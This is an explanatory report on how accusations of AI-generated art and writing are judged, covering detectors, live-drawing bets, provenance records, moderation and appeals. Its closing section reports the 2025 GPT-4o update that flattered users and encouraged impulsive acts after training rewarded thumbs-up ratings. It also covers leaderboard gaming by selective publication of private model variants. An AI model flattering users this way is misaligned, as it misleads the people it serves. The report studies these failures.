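Mohamed also looked at 106 comments on a fake 2024 recording of a Sudanese general. About 82% of the commenters distrusted that post too, but only about a tenth of their reasons mentioned AI. They more often attacked the person who posted it. People were right to distrust both posts, but they based that judgment largely on whom they trusted, and could just as easily have rejected a genuine recording for the same reason.

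#### Claims from 2026

*«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"; Βλαχάκης, 2026) describes genuine videos that people dismissed as AI-generated, in cases involving Tesla and the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Viewers can dismiss a video this way without any politician telling them to, if it contradicts what they want to believe.

Other recent claims are hard to classify. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the unrest. Popular AI (2026), in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, points out that he didn't say which images. Macron may well have been right that fakes were circulating, so this isn't a proven case of the liar's dividend. But nobody can check a claim about unspecified images, and such a claim could also make people doubt authentic footage.

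### What would prove an intent to harm?

A false accusation isn't proof of malice, since most people are bad at recognising AI content. A correct one isn't proof of good faith either. Evidence of intent has to come from how the accuser behaved, and most of it has an innocent explanation:

| Evidence | Why it suggests an intent to harm | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Messages planning a campaign | They may state the purpose openly | The organisers believe that the target broke a rule |
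| The same accusation under thousands of works | The accuser can't have examined them all | An overzealous person trusts a bad detector |
| Accusations only against competitors or opponents | Someone enforcing a rule would accuse others too | People look more closely at rivals' work |
| The accuser repeats the claim after seeing strong provenance evidence | They probably no longer believe it | They suspect that the evidence is fake |
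| The accuser edits or crops a comparison to mislead | They know that the honest version is weaker | They copied it from someone else |
| The accuser offers to drop the claim in return for money | They want to profit from the threat | Hardly any |

Messages and payment demands are the most convincing evidence of malice, but the target rarely sees the messages. The platform can see evidence the target can't, such as whether one person controls several of the reporting accounts. That is presumably why the clearest findings on mass reporting come from Meta, although even Meta can't know the motives of people who joined in with their own accounts.

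A sudden wave of reports is much weaker evidence, because it could come from a campaign or from a popular post that many people honestly find suspicious. In 2012, people accused a conservative group called Truth4Time of organising flags against gay-rights groups on Facebook. An administrator denied it and said the group had formed because gay-rights activists were flagging its members' posts. Crawford and Gillespie, who describe the case, think that organised flagging did take place but couldn't say which side was responsible.

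Even when there is proof against an organiser, the followers may have reported the work in good faith, as in the example of the knight.

Moderators who look for malicious accusers face the same base rate problem as people who look for AI content. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accusers are malicious, and that moderators use warning signs that pick out 80% of the malicious accusers and 10% of the honest ones. They would suspect 40 malicious accusers and 95 honest ones, so about 70% of the people they suspected would be honest.

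## How can disputed accusations be judged and false ones deterred?

Moderators can ask the accused how they made the work, run detection software, put some of the risk on accusers, or wait for wider agreement before acting. They usually can't settle an accusation by examining the work more closely or guessing at the accuser's motives. Detectors have improved so much since Stack Exchange tested them in 2023 that scanning a whole article now gives useful evidence, though people can misuse a scan. Accusations about pictures are harder to judge, because an artist who draws well in front of hundreds of viewers still can't prove how they made an earlier picture.

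### Drawing live

Some Chinese online communities for commissioning anime-style character art settle accusations with an "AI duidu", a bet in which the accused artist draws live. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, researchers interviewed 17 people who had taken part. Eleven had been accusers, five intermediaries and three accused artists, and two of the 17 had played two roles.

Either side can propose the bet, often after an argument in public comments. They agree on rules, and each gives an intermediary a stake, commonly two or three times the price of one of the artist's commissions. The artist then draws a new picture on a livestream, usually one similar to the disputed picture in character, angle or style. In seven cases the accuser chose the subject and revealed it only once the stream had begun, so the artist had no time to generate a picture to copy. Streams now normally last two hours,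 because some early ones ran too long.

Afterwards, viewers vote on whether the artist used AI for the original picture. Voters generally have to be recognised artists or prove that they have spent money on commissions. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided that the artist had used AI. After the vote, the intermediary pays the winner.

The earliest duidus involved no money. People added stakes to compensate anyone wrongly accused, and because artists could otherwise walk away from a challenge without losing anything. Stakes also make accusers risk something, which they rarely do elsewhere. But some artists proposed high stakes to scare off challengers, and an accuser who won't bet may lose credibility even with good evidence.

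Of the 20 bets that participants described, accusers won ten, eight fell through and two were still in progress. None cleared the artist. One participant estimated that only "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever vindicated themselves. Another thought vindications were rare because people seldom challenge artists whose work has no visible problems. Voters may also be biased against the accused. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows for certain which artists had used AI.

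#### Pressure on the accused

Other members may take a refusal as an admission of guilt, but one accuser said that refusing shouldn't be decisive because "there are plenty of socially anxious artists".

Accepting a challenge to draw live has its own problems. One artist drew for four hours after a full day's work and lost concentration when viewers started mocking them. In another case, the rules limited bathroom breaks to five minutes. Artists sometimes left mistakes alone because they feared that correcting a line would look suspicious. One artist thought that finishing a picture by hand was enough to win, and learned that it wasn't only after losing.

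Intermediaries have no formal qualifications or legal backing. One ran off with the money, and participants described others who took bribes or collected evidence for the accuser. Artists who lose a dispute may be blacklisted, and some have lost their certification on commission platforms because of mass reporting. One accused artist went to the police after being abused online, and the police opened a case. Artists who turn out to be innocent have few ways to restore their reputation.

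#### What a live drawing can prove

A livestream tests whether an artist can now draw something like the disputed picture, not whether they drew that picture. Suppose that 80% of innocent artists convince the voters and the rest fail because of nerves. Suppose also that half of the artists who used AI can't draw at the required level, and only 10% of them pass. The other half are skilled and used AI to save time, so 80% of them pass. Overall, 45% of the artists who used AI would pass.

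If viewers thought AI use was 50% likely, a pass should lower their estimate to 36%, and a failure should raise it to 73%. Neither result is close to proof. When an artist's earlier work already shows the necessary skill, a pass should barely change their estimate, since the artist would probably have passed whether or not they used AI.

Artists can also cheat, for instance by copying from a reference outside the camera's view or hiring a stand-in. Most participants still valued duidus, mainly because they thought the threat of one discourages people from secretly using AI.

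### Drafts, edit histories and content credentials

Before duidus became common, accused artists often published layered files or recordings of their process. Participants said such evidence had lost credibility because AI can now fake it. Unlike a new drawing, however, these records concern the disputed work itself.

| Record | What it can show | How someone could get round it | Innocent people who may lack it |
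|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and layered files | The work developed in stages | Creating the drafts afterwards | Anyone who deletes or overwrites old files |
| Edit history in a writing program | When each passage appeared, and whether it arrived all at once | Retyping AI text by hand | Anyone who writes on paper or switches programs |
| Screen recording | Each stroke or sentence as it appears | Copying from another screen, or faking the recording | Anyone who didn't expect an accusation |
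| Content credentials | Which camera or program made or changed a file | Photographing an AI picture on a screen | Anyone with older equipment |

Content credentials are signed records that follow an industry standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The camera or editing program logs its actions, computes a hash (a short code that changes if the file changes), and signs the record with a secret key. Other software can then use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

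A valid signature shows that nobody has tampered with a picture's credentials, the record of how it was made, but that record may leave out something important. A painting program can correctly log every brushstroke while the artist traces an AI picture on a second monitor. Many sites strip the credentials when somebody uploads a file, so a picture without them isn't suspicious.

AI companies can mark their output. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) mentions that Claude now adds a watermark to the text it generates. Finding that watermark would be strong evidence that the text came from Claude. A missing watermark wouldn't clear an accused author, who could have used another chatbot or rewritten the text.

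Records are most convincing when the accused couldn't have changed them later. A draft emailed to an editor a year ago is better evidence than a folder on the author's own computer, because the editor has a copy too. But even good records take much longer to assemble than the few seconds needed to post an accusation. Moderators could reduce this burden by asking for records privately and accepting whatever kind the person has.

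### Substack and Pangram

On 21 July 2026, the newsletter platform Substack gave readers a button that scans a text with Pangram's detector and estimates how much of it is AI-generated. According to Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026), the button works only on texts of more than 100 words published after that date. Authors can scan their drafts and add a "How I make this" statement about their process.

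CJR reports that the partnership began when Jasmine Sun, a writer who had worked at Substack, urged its chief executive, Chris Best, to work with Pangram and introduced him to Pangram's Max Spero. Best wanted to stop "Claudefishing", in which readers unknowingly spend time on text that no human wrote.

404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’* reports that many writers objected. Some feared that a single mistake could ruin an innocent writer's reputation. Others, who used AI openly, thought the scans treated them unfairly. Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes a newsletter about AI, liked the process statements but thought that scores prevent conversation because they start from suspicion.

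Substack says that AI-detection scans don't affect which posts it promotes. Authors can switch detection off for a post, or report and remove a scan they believe is wrong. These options protect authors from false positives, but authors who did use AI can also use them. Readers may therefore treat a missing scan the way they treat a refused duidu.

#### How often does it flag human writing?

Spero told 404 Media that Pangram wrongly flags roughly one human text in 10,000. Three independent tests of Pangram used texts from before ChatGPT's release. Reagle, in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, ran Pangram on students' reading responses. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used passages of about 500 words by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial version, Pangram 4, on random web pages from before 2022.

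| Test | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | Highest plausible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagle | 278 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |

The last column gives the upper limit at 95% confidence. Only the web page test is large enough to be a useful check on the company's figure, and its result is almost exactly one in 10,000. However, Pangram may have trained its software on some of the same old pages, which would make the test too easy. None of these tests measures how the rate varies between groups of writers, such as people still learning English.

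If 5% of a million posts are AI-generated and Pangram catches 90% of them, it will correctly flag 45,000 posts and wrongly flag about 95. Nearly all its flags would be right, which is far better than the detectors of 2023 managed. The 95 wrongly flagged authors would still have a serious problem, particularly if readers have heard that the software is practically never wrong.

Pangram offers both a commercial detector and a free open model, and an accuser who used the free model can't cite the commercial version's error rate. In Visokay and colleagues' study, the free model wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages.

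A clean scan is weaker evidence of human writing than a flag is of AI writing. Pangram caught all 297 of Epoch AI's passages from simple prompts, but missed 10% of those in which a model imitated a particular author, and a quarter of the scientific ones. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) finds that most AI texts with high Pangram scores no longer had them after software "humanized" the texts. So an innocent author can't clear their name just by passing a scan.

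#### Asking a second detector

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an earlier version of Pangram with another detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 490 of the 500 articles that Pangram labeled human, but disagreed on 108 of the 500 that Pangram flagged for AI use, labeling them human. Nobody knew whether those 108 articles actually contained AI text, so either Pangram had wrongly flagged human writing or GPTZero had missed AI text.

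Requiring two detectors to agree can greatly reduce false positives, as Visokay and colleagues found in a test on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Their two main detectors were Pangram's open model, which learned from labelled examples, and Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. A rule requiring both flags would have had a false positive rate of 0.3%, far lower than the open model's alone.

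But the rule would miss any AI text that either detector missed. A second detector from the same company may add little, since Pangram's two models tended to miss the same AI texts.

#### Scanning until something turns up

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, describes being accused over a year-old essay. Pangram rated one passage of about 300 words 100% AI-generated with high confidence, but rated the entire 5,000-word essay 100% human, also with high confidence. When deBoer cut the passage into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those human as well.

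DeBoer denies using AI, and nobody else can be sure, but the ratings contradict each other either way. In another test, deBoer added 71 words by ChatGPT to a 239-word paragraph written in 2017. About 23% of the combined text was AI-generated, but Pangram reported 100%.

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes similar cases, in which Pangram classified identical sentences differently after the text around them changed. An accuser can therefore influence the result by choosing what to paste. The examples are deliberately awkward, so they don't show how often Pangram is wrong in normal use.

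An accuser can also scan a great deal of text and publish only the passages a detector flags. A screenshot of one flagged paragraph doesn't show how many others were scanned. DeBoer estimates that he has published about 18,000 paragraphs since ChatGPT's release. If Pangram wrongly flagged one paragraph in 10,000, it would flag 1.8 of them on average even if a human wrote every word, and the chance of at least one flag would be about 83%. The real false-positive rate for single paragraphs may differ.

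Substack's announcement opened with a quotation from deBoer about wanting human art. Tech Trenches notes that the announcement didn't link to deBoer's critique of Pangram, published two days earlier. Requarth writes in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that Spero has used Pangram to accuse individual journalists by name. Such publicity can bring Pangram customers, which is a good reason to rely on outside tests of its accuracy.

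A fair accuser would run the whole text through an AI detector, state the detector's version and say how many other texts they had scanned. Moderators could require this before they look at a result.

### Leftover code and invented references

Some clues practically never occur in human work, such as the code from Claude that fans found in 38 stories on AO3. To help readers find more, the fans published an AO3 "skin" that makes the code visible. Readers normally install skins to change how the site looks.

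By publishing the method, the group also taught authors how to evade it. Fansplaining points out that they can delete the code by hand. Finding the code doesn't prove that Claude wrote the story, either. One author said they had used Claude only to proofread and format a story, and turned off comments after receiving death threats.

English Wikipedia uses similar clues to decide which pages to delete. Since August 2025, editors have been able to nominate a suspected AI article for speedy deletion, which skips the usual week of discussion. They need a clear sign that nobody checked a chatbot's output, such as a phrase meant for the chatbot's user ("Here is your Wikipedia article on") or a reference to a publication that doesn't exist. Promotional language or too many dashes can add to the evidence but aren't enough alone.

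In March 2026, Wikipedia's community banned editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit their own text or to translate. Editors still need more than a suspicious writing style to justify a sanction, because some people write like chatbots. They are supposed to consider whether the text meets Wikipedia's content rules and look at the person's other recent edits.

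Wikipedia's standard catches more AI-generated text than Stack Exchange's short-lived demand for an admission, and anyone can check the evidence, for example by searching for a cited book and finding that it doesn't exist. An AI user who removes the chatbot's phrases and checks the references will probably get through, although the article may then do less damage. Wikipedia also publishes its guide to the signs of AI writing, which shows accused editors what made people suspicious but can also help AI users avoid detection.

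In September 2026, English Wikipedia switched on a tool that warns people when they paste text containing a chatbot's metadata, and other language editions followed in October. The tool relies on the same sort of leftover as the AO3 skin, but it warns the author before publication, so someone who didn't know the rule can stop without being accused in public.

### Making accusers give reasons

A flag with no explanation gives the moderator nothing to check. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) asked 2,936 Americans to report a post using one of 54 versions of a reporting form. Participants felt they had more of a say when the form included a text box for their objections, and found the process more transparent when the form showed the community's guidelines.

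Shim and Jhaver measured how people felt about the form, not whether their flags were correct. Participants also asked for protection against people who use false flags to get acceptable posts removed, but the experiment didn't test any such protection.

An accuser's reason can help a moderator settle a case quickly if it links to an earlier source or points to a leftover prompt. If three hundred reports gave the same reason word for word, that would also suggest they have a common origin. But r/RealOrAI requires a reason for every accusation and still misjudges a third of its real posts, because people can always find some odd detail to mention. Organisers of mass reporting can also now ask a chatbot for three hundred differently worded reasons.

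### Giving more weight to reliable reporters

Platforms could instead learn whose flags tend to be right. Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*, designed an algorithm called Detective for this purpose. They had false news stories in mind, but the same steps could apply to undisclosed AI pictures:

1. For each reporter, estimate how often they flag AI pictures they see and how often they flag human ones. Both estimates start out very uncertain.
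2. Collect the day's flags.
3. For each reporter, randomly draw a pair of rates that fits their record so far. The longer the record, the less the draws vary.
4. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each picture is AI-generated.
5. Multiply that probability by the number of people still likely to see the picture, and send the pictures with the highest results to an expert.
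6. Remove those that the expert confirms are AI-generated, and use all of the expert's verdicts to update the reporters' records.

The random draw keeps the system from relying only on reporters whose flags have already been checked. Occasionally a newcomer gets a favourable draw, their flag sends a picture to the expert, and the system records whether they were right.

The table shows four invented reporters on a forum where 10% of pictures are AI-generated. It uses average estimates instead of random draws, and starts each record with one imaginary flag and one imaginary pass. The weight is the first rate divided by the second.

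| Reporter | AI pictures flagged | Human pictures flagged | Weight of a flag | Probability of AI after one flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 of 10 | 1 of 20 | 8.3 | 48% |
| Flags nearly everything | 8 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 0.97 | 10% |
| Mostly flags human artists | 1 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 0.33 | 4% |
| New | None seen | None seen | 1 | 10% |

A flag from the third reporter makes it less likely that the picture is AI-generated. The system doesn't have to determine whether this person is malicious or just bad at judging pictures.

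Tschiatschek and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated news and flags on a real network of Facebook friendships. It prevented more of the spread of false stories than methods that didn't learn about individual users.

The algorithm is hard to apply to AI accusations mainly because it treats the expert's judgment as correct. A fact-checker can often find out whether an event took place, but a moderator may be unable to tell who painted the knight. If moderators mistake polished paintings for AI, the system will reward reporters who make the same mistake. A platform could avoid this by scoring reporters only on cases with strong provenance evidence, or on test pictures whose origin it knows.

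The calculation also treats flags as independent. Suppose each of the rival illustrator's 300 followers has a weight of just 1.05, hardly better than guessing. Multiplying these weights together gives more than two million, so the system would rate the knight as almost certainly AI-generated. To avoid this, it would have to detect that the flags came from one appeal and count them roughly as one. A patient attacker could also build up a good record on obvious cases and then use it against a chosen target.

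### Two laws about reports

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to warn people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" reports, and then to stop processing their reports for a reasonable period. Platforms must consider how many unfounded reports the person sent, what share of their total these were, how serious the consequences were and, if possible, what the person intended. Small companies are exempt.

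Under the Act's preamble, a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson can see that it is unfounded without any real analysis. That would cover a claim that ChatGPT wrote a book published in 2018, before ChatGPT existed, but hardly any false accusation against a new painting. The article covers notices about illegal content, but passing off an AI picture as a painting often breaks only a forum's rules. It also targets people who frequently submit unfounded notices, so it would not apply to 300 followers who each send one false report.

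Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A request must include a signature, enough information to locate the image and a statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without consent.

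The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the law encourages false removal requests. The law has no specific penalty for making one and doesn't require platforms to let the poster contest a removal. A platform risks action by the Federal Trade Commission if it ignores a valid request, but it isn't liable for removing a lawful image in good faith. Platforms without enough staff to investigate will therefore tend to delete whatever people report. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which supports victims of such images, welcomed the law's criminal penalties but warned that people could misuse the removal process.

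The case for removing these images quickly is still strong, because they can do severe harm within hours. If leaving an unlawful image up is twenty times as harmful as removing a lawful one, removal is the less harmful choice on average once the chance that the image is unlawful exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A disputed painting rarely does harm by staying up another week, so the same deadline would make little sense for accusations of AI use.

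Even when a platform removes intimate images quickly, it can still check the request afterwards. US copyright law lets the poster send a counter-notice, after which the platform generally restores the material unless the complainant sues. It also makes people liable for damages if they knowingly make false claims.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, is designed to stop one side from outvoting the other. Contributors write notes about posts they consider misleading, and others rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if people who have tended to disagree in the past rate it helpful.

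Wojcik and colleagues (2022) explain the core calculation in *Birdwatch*, named after an earlier version of the system. It predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is a general average, and *i*ᵤ is higher for users who rate most notes favourably. The two *f* values describe viewpoints, so their product is positive when the user and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint.

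The software finds all these values, without any data on who is on the left or right, by fitting its predictions to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier on *i*ₙ than on the viewpoints, so the software treats a note as generally helpful only when shared viewpoints can't easily explain its ratings. In the published version, a note needed an *i*ₙ of about 0.4 to appear.

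Take two notes, each with ratings from 90 people on one side (*f*ᵤ = 1) and ten on the other (*f*ᵤ = −1). To keep the example simple, it ignores the penalty and sets *μ* + *i*ᵤ to 0.3 for everyone:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the larger side | 80% | 95% |
| Helpful ratings from the smaller side | 80% | 5% |
| Helpful ratings overall | 80% | 86% |
| Viewpoint of the note, *f*ₙ | 0 | 0.45 |
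| Helpfulness of the note, *i*ₙ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Shown to everyone? | Yes | No |

Note B would win an ordinary vote only because one side supplied most of the voters. X has since added more models and checks to this calculation.

#### Notes about AI media

Chrysidis and colleagues found that the first Community Note on X took longer to appear on AI videos than on authentic videos with misleading descriptions, with medians of 11.3 and 9.1 hours. Once a video had a note, contributors agreed on a verdict for 36% of the AI videos and 30% of the misdescribed ones. For images, this gap was only about two percentage points.

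Most posts with notes therefore never get a verdict. Chrysidis and colleagues cite research showing that only about 11.5% of proposed notes were published and that the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 58% of all notes. In tests during the pilot, people who saw a note were 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post. A later analysis, however, found no significant reduction in engagement after the full launch, probably because notes appear too late.

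For people whose genuine photographs look fake, what matters most is how often published notes wrongly label images as AI-generated. Chrysidis and colleagues' data can't be used to measure this because the researchers sorted posts partly by the notes' content, so a real photograph with a mistaken note could count as an AI image.

The agreement rule protects people from one-sided campaigns, but not from mistakes that both sides make. Left-wing and right-wing viewers would probably both have misjudged the photograph of American troops in Afghanistan. Contributors also cite answers from chatbots such as Grok and ChatGPT as evidence, and people on both sides could believe the same wrong answer.

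An art forum would struggle to copy the system, which needs many ratings from the same people to identify who usually disagrees. The relevant divide might be between members who tolerate AI tools and members who hate them. If the forum bans AI, most of the members who tolerate it may already have left.

### Appeals

The invented forum from the start of this report removed 160 of 1,000 posts, of which 90 were human-made. Suppose all 90 innocent authors appeal, along with 35 of the 70 authors who used AI. A reviewer examines their provenance evidence and restores 72 of the 90 human posts (80%) and, mistakenly, seven of the 35 AI posts (20%). Of the 81 posts that stay removed, 63 are AI-generated, so precision rises from 44% to 78%.

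If only 30 of the innocent authors appeal, the reviewer restores 24 of their posts, 66 human posts stay down, and precision reaches only 49%. An appeal process therefore helps much less if people don't know about it, have no records or think nobody will listen.

An appeal's success also depends on the reviewer having something new to consider. Moderators who look at the same picture again with the same assumptions about AI art will probably repeat their mistake. A different reviewer who can see the drafts has a better chance of noticing it.

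The Digital Services Act's appeal rights help accused users in the EU more than its rule on unfounded notices does. Larger platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a removal or suspension, including one under the platform's own rules. Platforms can't rely on software alone to decide these complaints. Users can then go to a certified outside body, although its decisions aren't binding. These rights don't clearly cover a wrong "AI-generated" label or a decision by a subreddit's volunteer moderators.

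Restoring the work also won't undo a public accusation, because many people who saw the accusation will never hear about the appeal. Moderators can at least post the correction where the accusation appeared and pin it above the old comments.

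## Where does the oversight of AI systems already depend on many human judges?

Crowds also judge AI systems themselves. Chatbot users rate answers, visitors to a website vote on which of two models did better, and people report biased or dangerous behaviour to companies and public databases. These are all forms of crowd oversight, which uses ratings, votes or reports from many people to judge or correct AI systems.

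| Form | Who judges | What they see | How the judgements are combined | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in training | Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The answer they just received | Software turns the ratings into part of a training signal | The model produces more of what people liked |
| Public leaderboards | Visitors who choose to vote | Two anonymous answers to their own question | A statistical model turns the votes into scores | Developers and customers choose models by rank |
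| User-led audits | Users who suspect a bias | Their own results and those that others share | Discussion, sometimes followed by an expert test | The company may change the system |
| Flaw reports | Researchers and users | Behaviour that they triggered or ran into | Reviewers assess each report | The developer may fix or document the flaw |
| Incident databases | Anyone who submits a case, then editors | Mostly news articles | Editors group the reports about each event | Researchers study the patterns |

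It's hard to say how accurate any of these crowds are. Unlike the question of whether a painting is AI-generated, the question of which of two poems is better often has no correct answer. Reports of flaws are easier to check, but nobody seems to have published a general figure for how many are valid.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

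A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how user ratings contributed. In one stage of training, the model answers prompts, and software scores each answer using several "reward signals", such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

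OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that a user describes a bad business plan and the model could give either a frank answer or a flattering one:

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Score from user ratings | 0.6 | 0.9 |
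| Total if ratings count for 20% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Total if ratings count for 60% | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The higher weight on ratings makes training favour flattery. Collecting ten times as many ratings wouldn't help, because it would only measure more precisely how much people like being flattered. Users know what they enjoy, but someone whose plan gets praise may click thumbs-up months before the plan fails. OpenAI's first statement likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

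#### Why the checks missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The test results generally looked good, but none of the automated tests required for launch measured sycophancy.

The trial was a poor check on the new training signal because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. This shared bias made the two crowds' agreement much weaker evidence than it seemed.

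OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI launched it anyway because of good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The experts' vague doubts were right in this case, but one case doesn't show how often such doubts are right. It therefore isn't enough to conclude that the experts should have overruled the crowd. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease is weak evidence about any particular one. OpenAI hasn't said how many earlier updates drew similar comments and turned out fine.

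Users also helped uncover the problem. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A company can learn more from people who can describe what bothers them than from a thumbs-down.

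All of this comes from OpenAI's own early assessment, which doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, such as the model's use of memory of past conversations. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when trial results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It didn't promise to stop using ratings, which it considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

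### How votes become a leaderboard

The best-known public vote on AI models takes place on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say both are bad, and sees the models' names only after voting. Voters can't favour a famous company because of its name, and they don't see earlier votes that might sway them.

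Simply ranking models by how often they win would be unfair to those that faced stronger opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise results. It gives each model one score, and the gap between two scores determines the chance that one model beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises that chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 points raises it to about 91%. Software searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable, usually counting a tie as half a win for each side.

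This also lets Arena compare models that were never paired against each other. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should beat it about 76% of the time. The method assumes one number can describe each model, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that this assumption fails for models that give similar answers.

#### What are people voting for?

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* notes that Arena's founding paper found its votes agreed with expert judgement, though this doesn't mean that voters check every claim. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reviews research on such votes and concludes that they reward answers that seem helpful but do little to ensure that answers are correct, honest or safe. A leaderboard can therefore favour pleasing answers, as thumbs-up ratings do.

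The voters are also an unusual group. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the data depend on who chooses to use the site and who then votes. The voters' prompts also reflect their interests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a set of 33,000 Arena samples with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

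Even sincere voters want different things. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena comparisons of 52 models in 116 languages. They report that 72% of the votes with a clear winner cancel out, meaning that another vote on the same two models went the other way. (Their abstract says nearly two thirds.)

Votes can cancel out and still leave a clear favourite. If 64 of 100 people prefer one model and 36 prefer the other, 72 votes cancel out, but the first model still leads by 28. The more serious problem is that groups of voters can disagree consistently. If 80% of one group prefer A and 80% of an equally large group prefer B, the leaderboard will show a tie even though each group has a clear preference.

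Moondra and colleagues found much more agreement among people who wrote in the same language. The top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places in the rankings for separate language families, and one of them, Grok-4, came last in the Afro-Asiatic family. Some of these differences may be noise, because the researchers fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes. But a company choosing a chatbot for Arabic speakers should be wary of the overall ranking.

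They also report that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena's website in May 2026. They give the leader a 53% chance of beating the model in 50th place. The usual formula gives 57% for a 50-point gap, which is still close to even.

#### Two votes out of 57,477

When models are so close, a few votes can decide which one comes first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes they could remove to change the leader. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, the number was two. In those two votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it moved from second place to first.

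*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) used a different search on the same number of votes and needed to remove five, but reversing only three was enough.

These results show that the top two models were practically tied, not that two careless visitors are likely to change the leader. The researchers looked for the most influential votes, and when Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed votes at random, the overall ranking barely moved. Putting one model clearly ahead of another, allowing for statistical uncertainty, took about 13 times as many altered votes on average.

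Huang and colleagues found that the ranking in MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was more stable. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. They suggest that the expert judges and better questions made the ranking more stable. But MT-bench compared only six models, and it's easier to get a stable ranking of six models of very different quality than of dozens of similar ones.

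Careless, random votes can change a ranking of models if there are enough of them. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

#### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer can gain from chance even when everyone votes honestly. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Developers could see how their versions scored and publish only the best result.

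Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and chance typically moves each measured score by about ten points, roughly the uncertainty that Singh and colleagues report for their own entries. The highest-scoring copy will score about 1,220 on average, although it's no better than the other 26.

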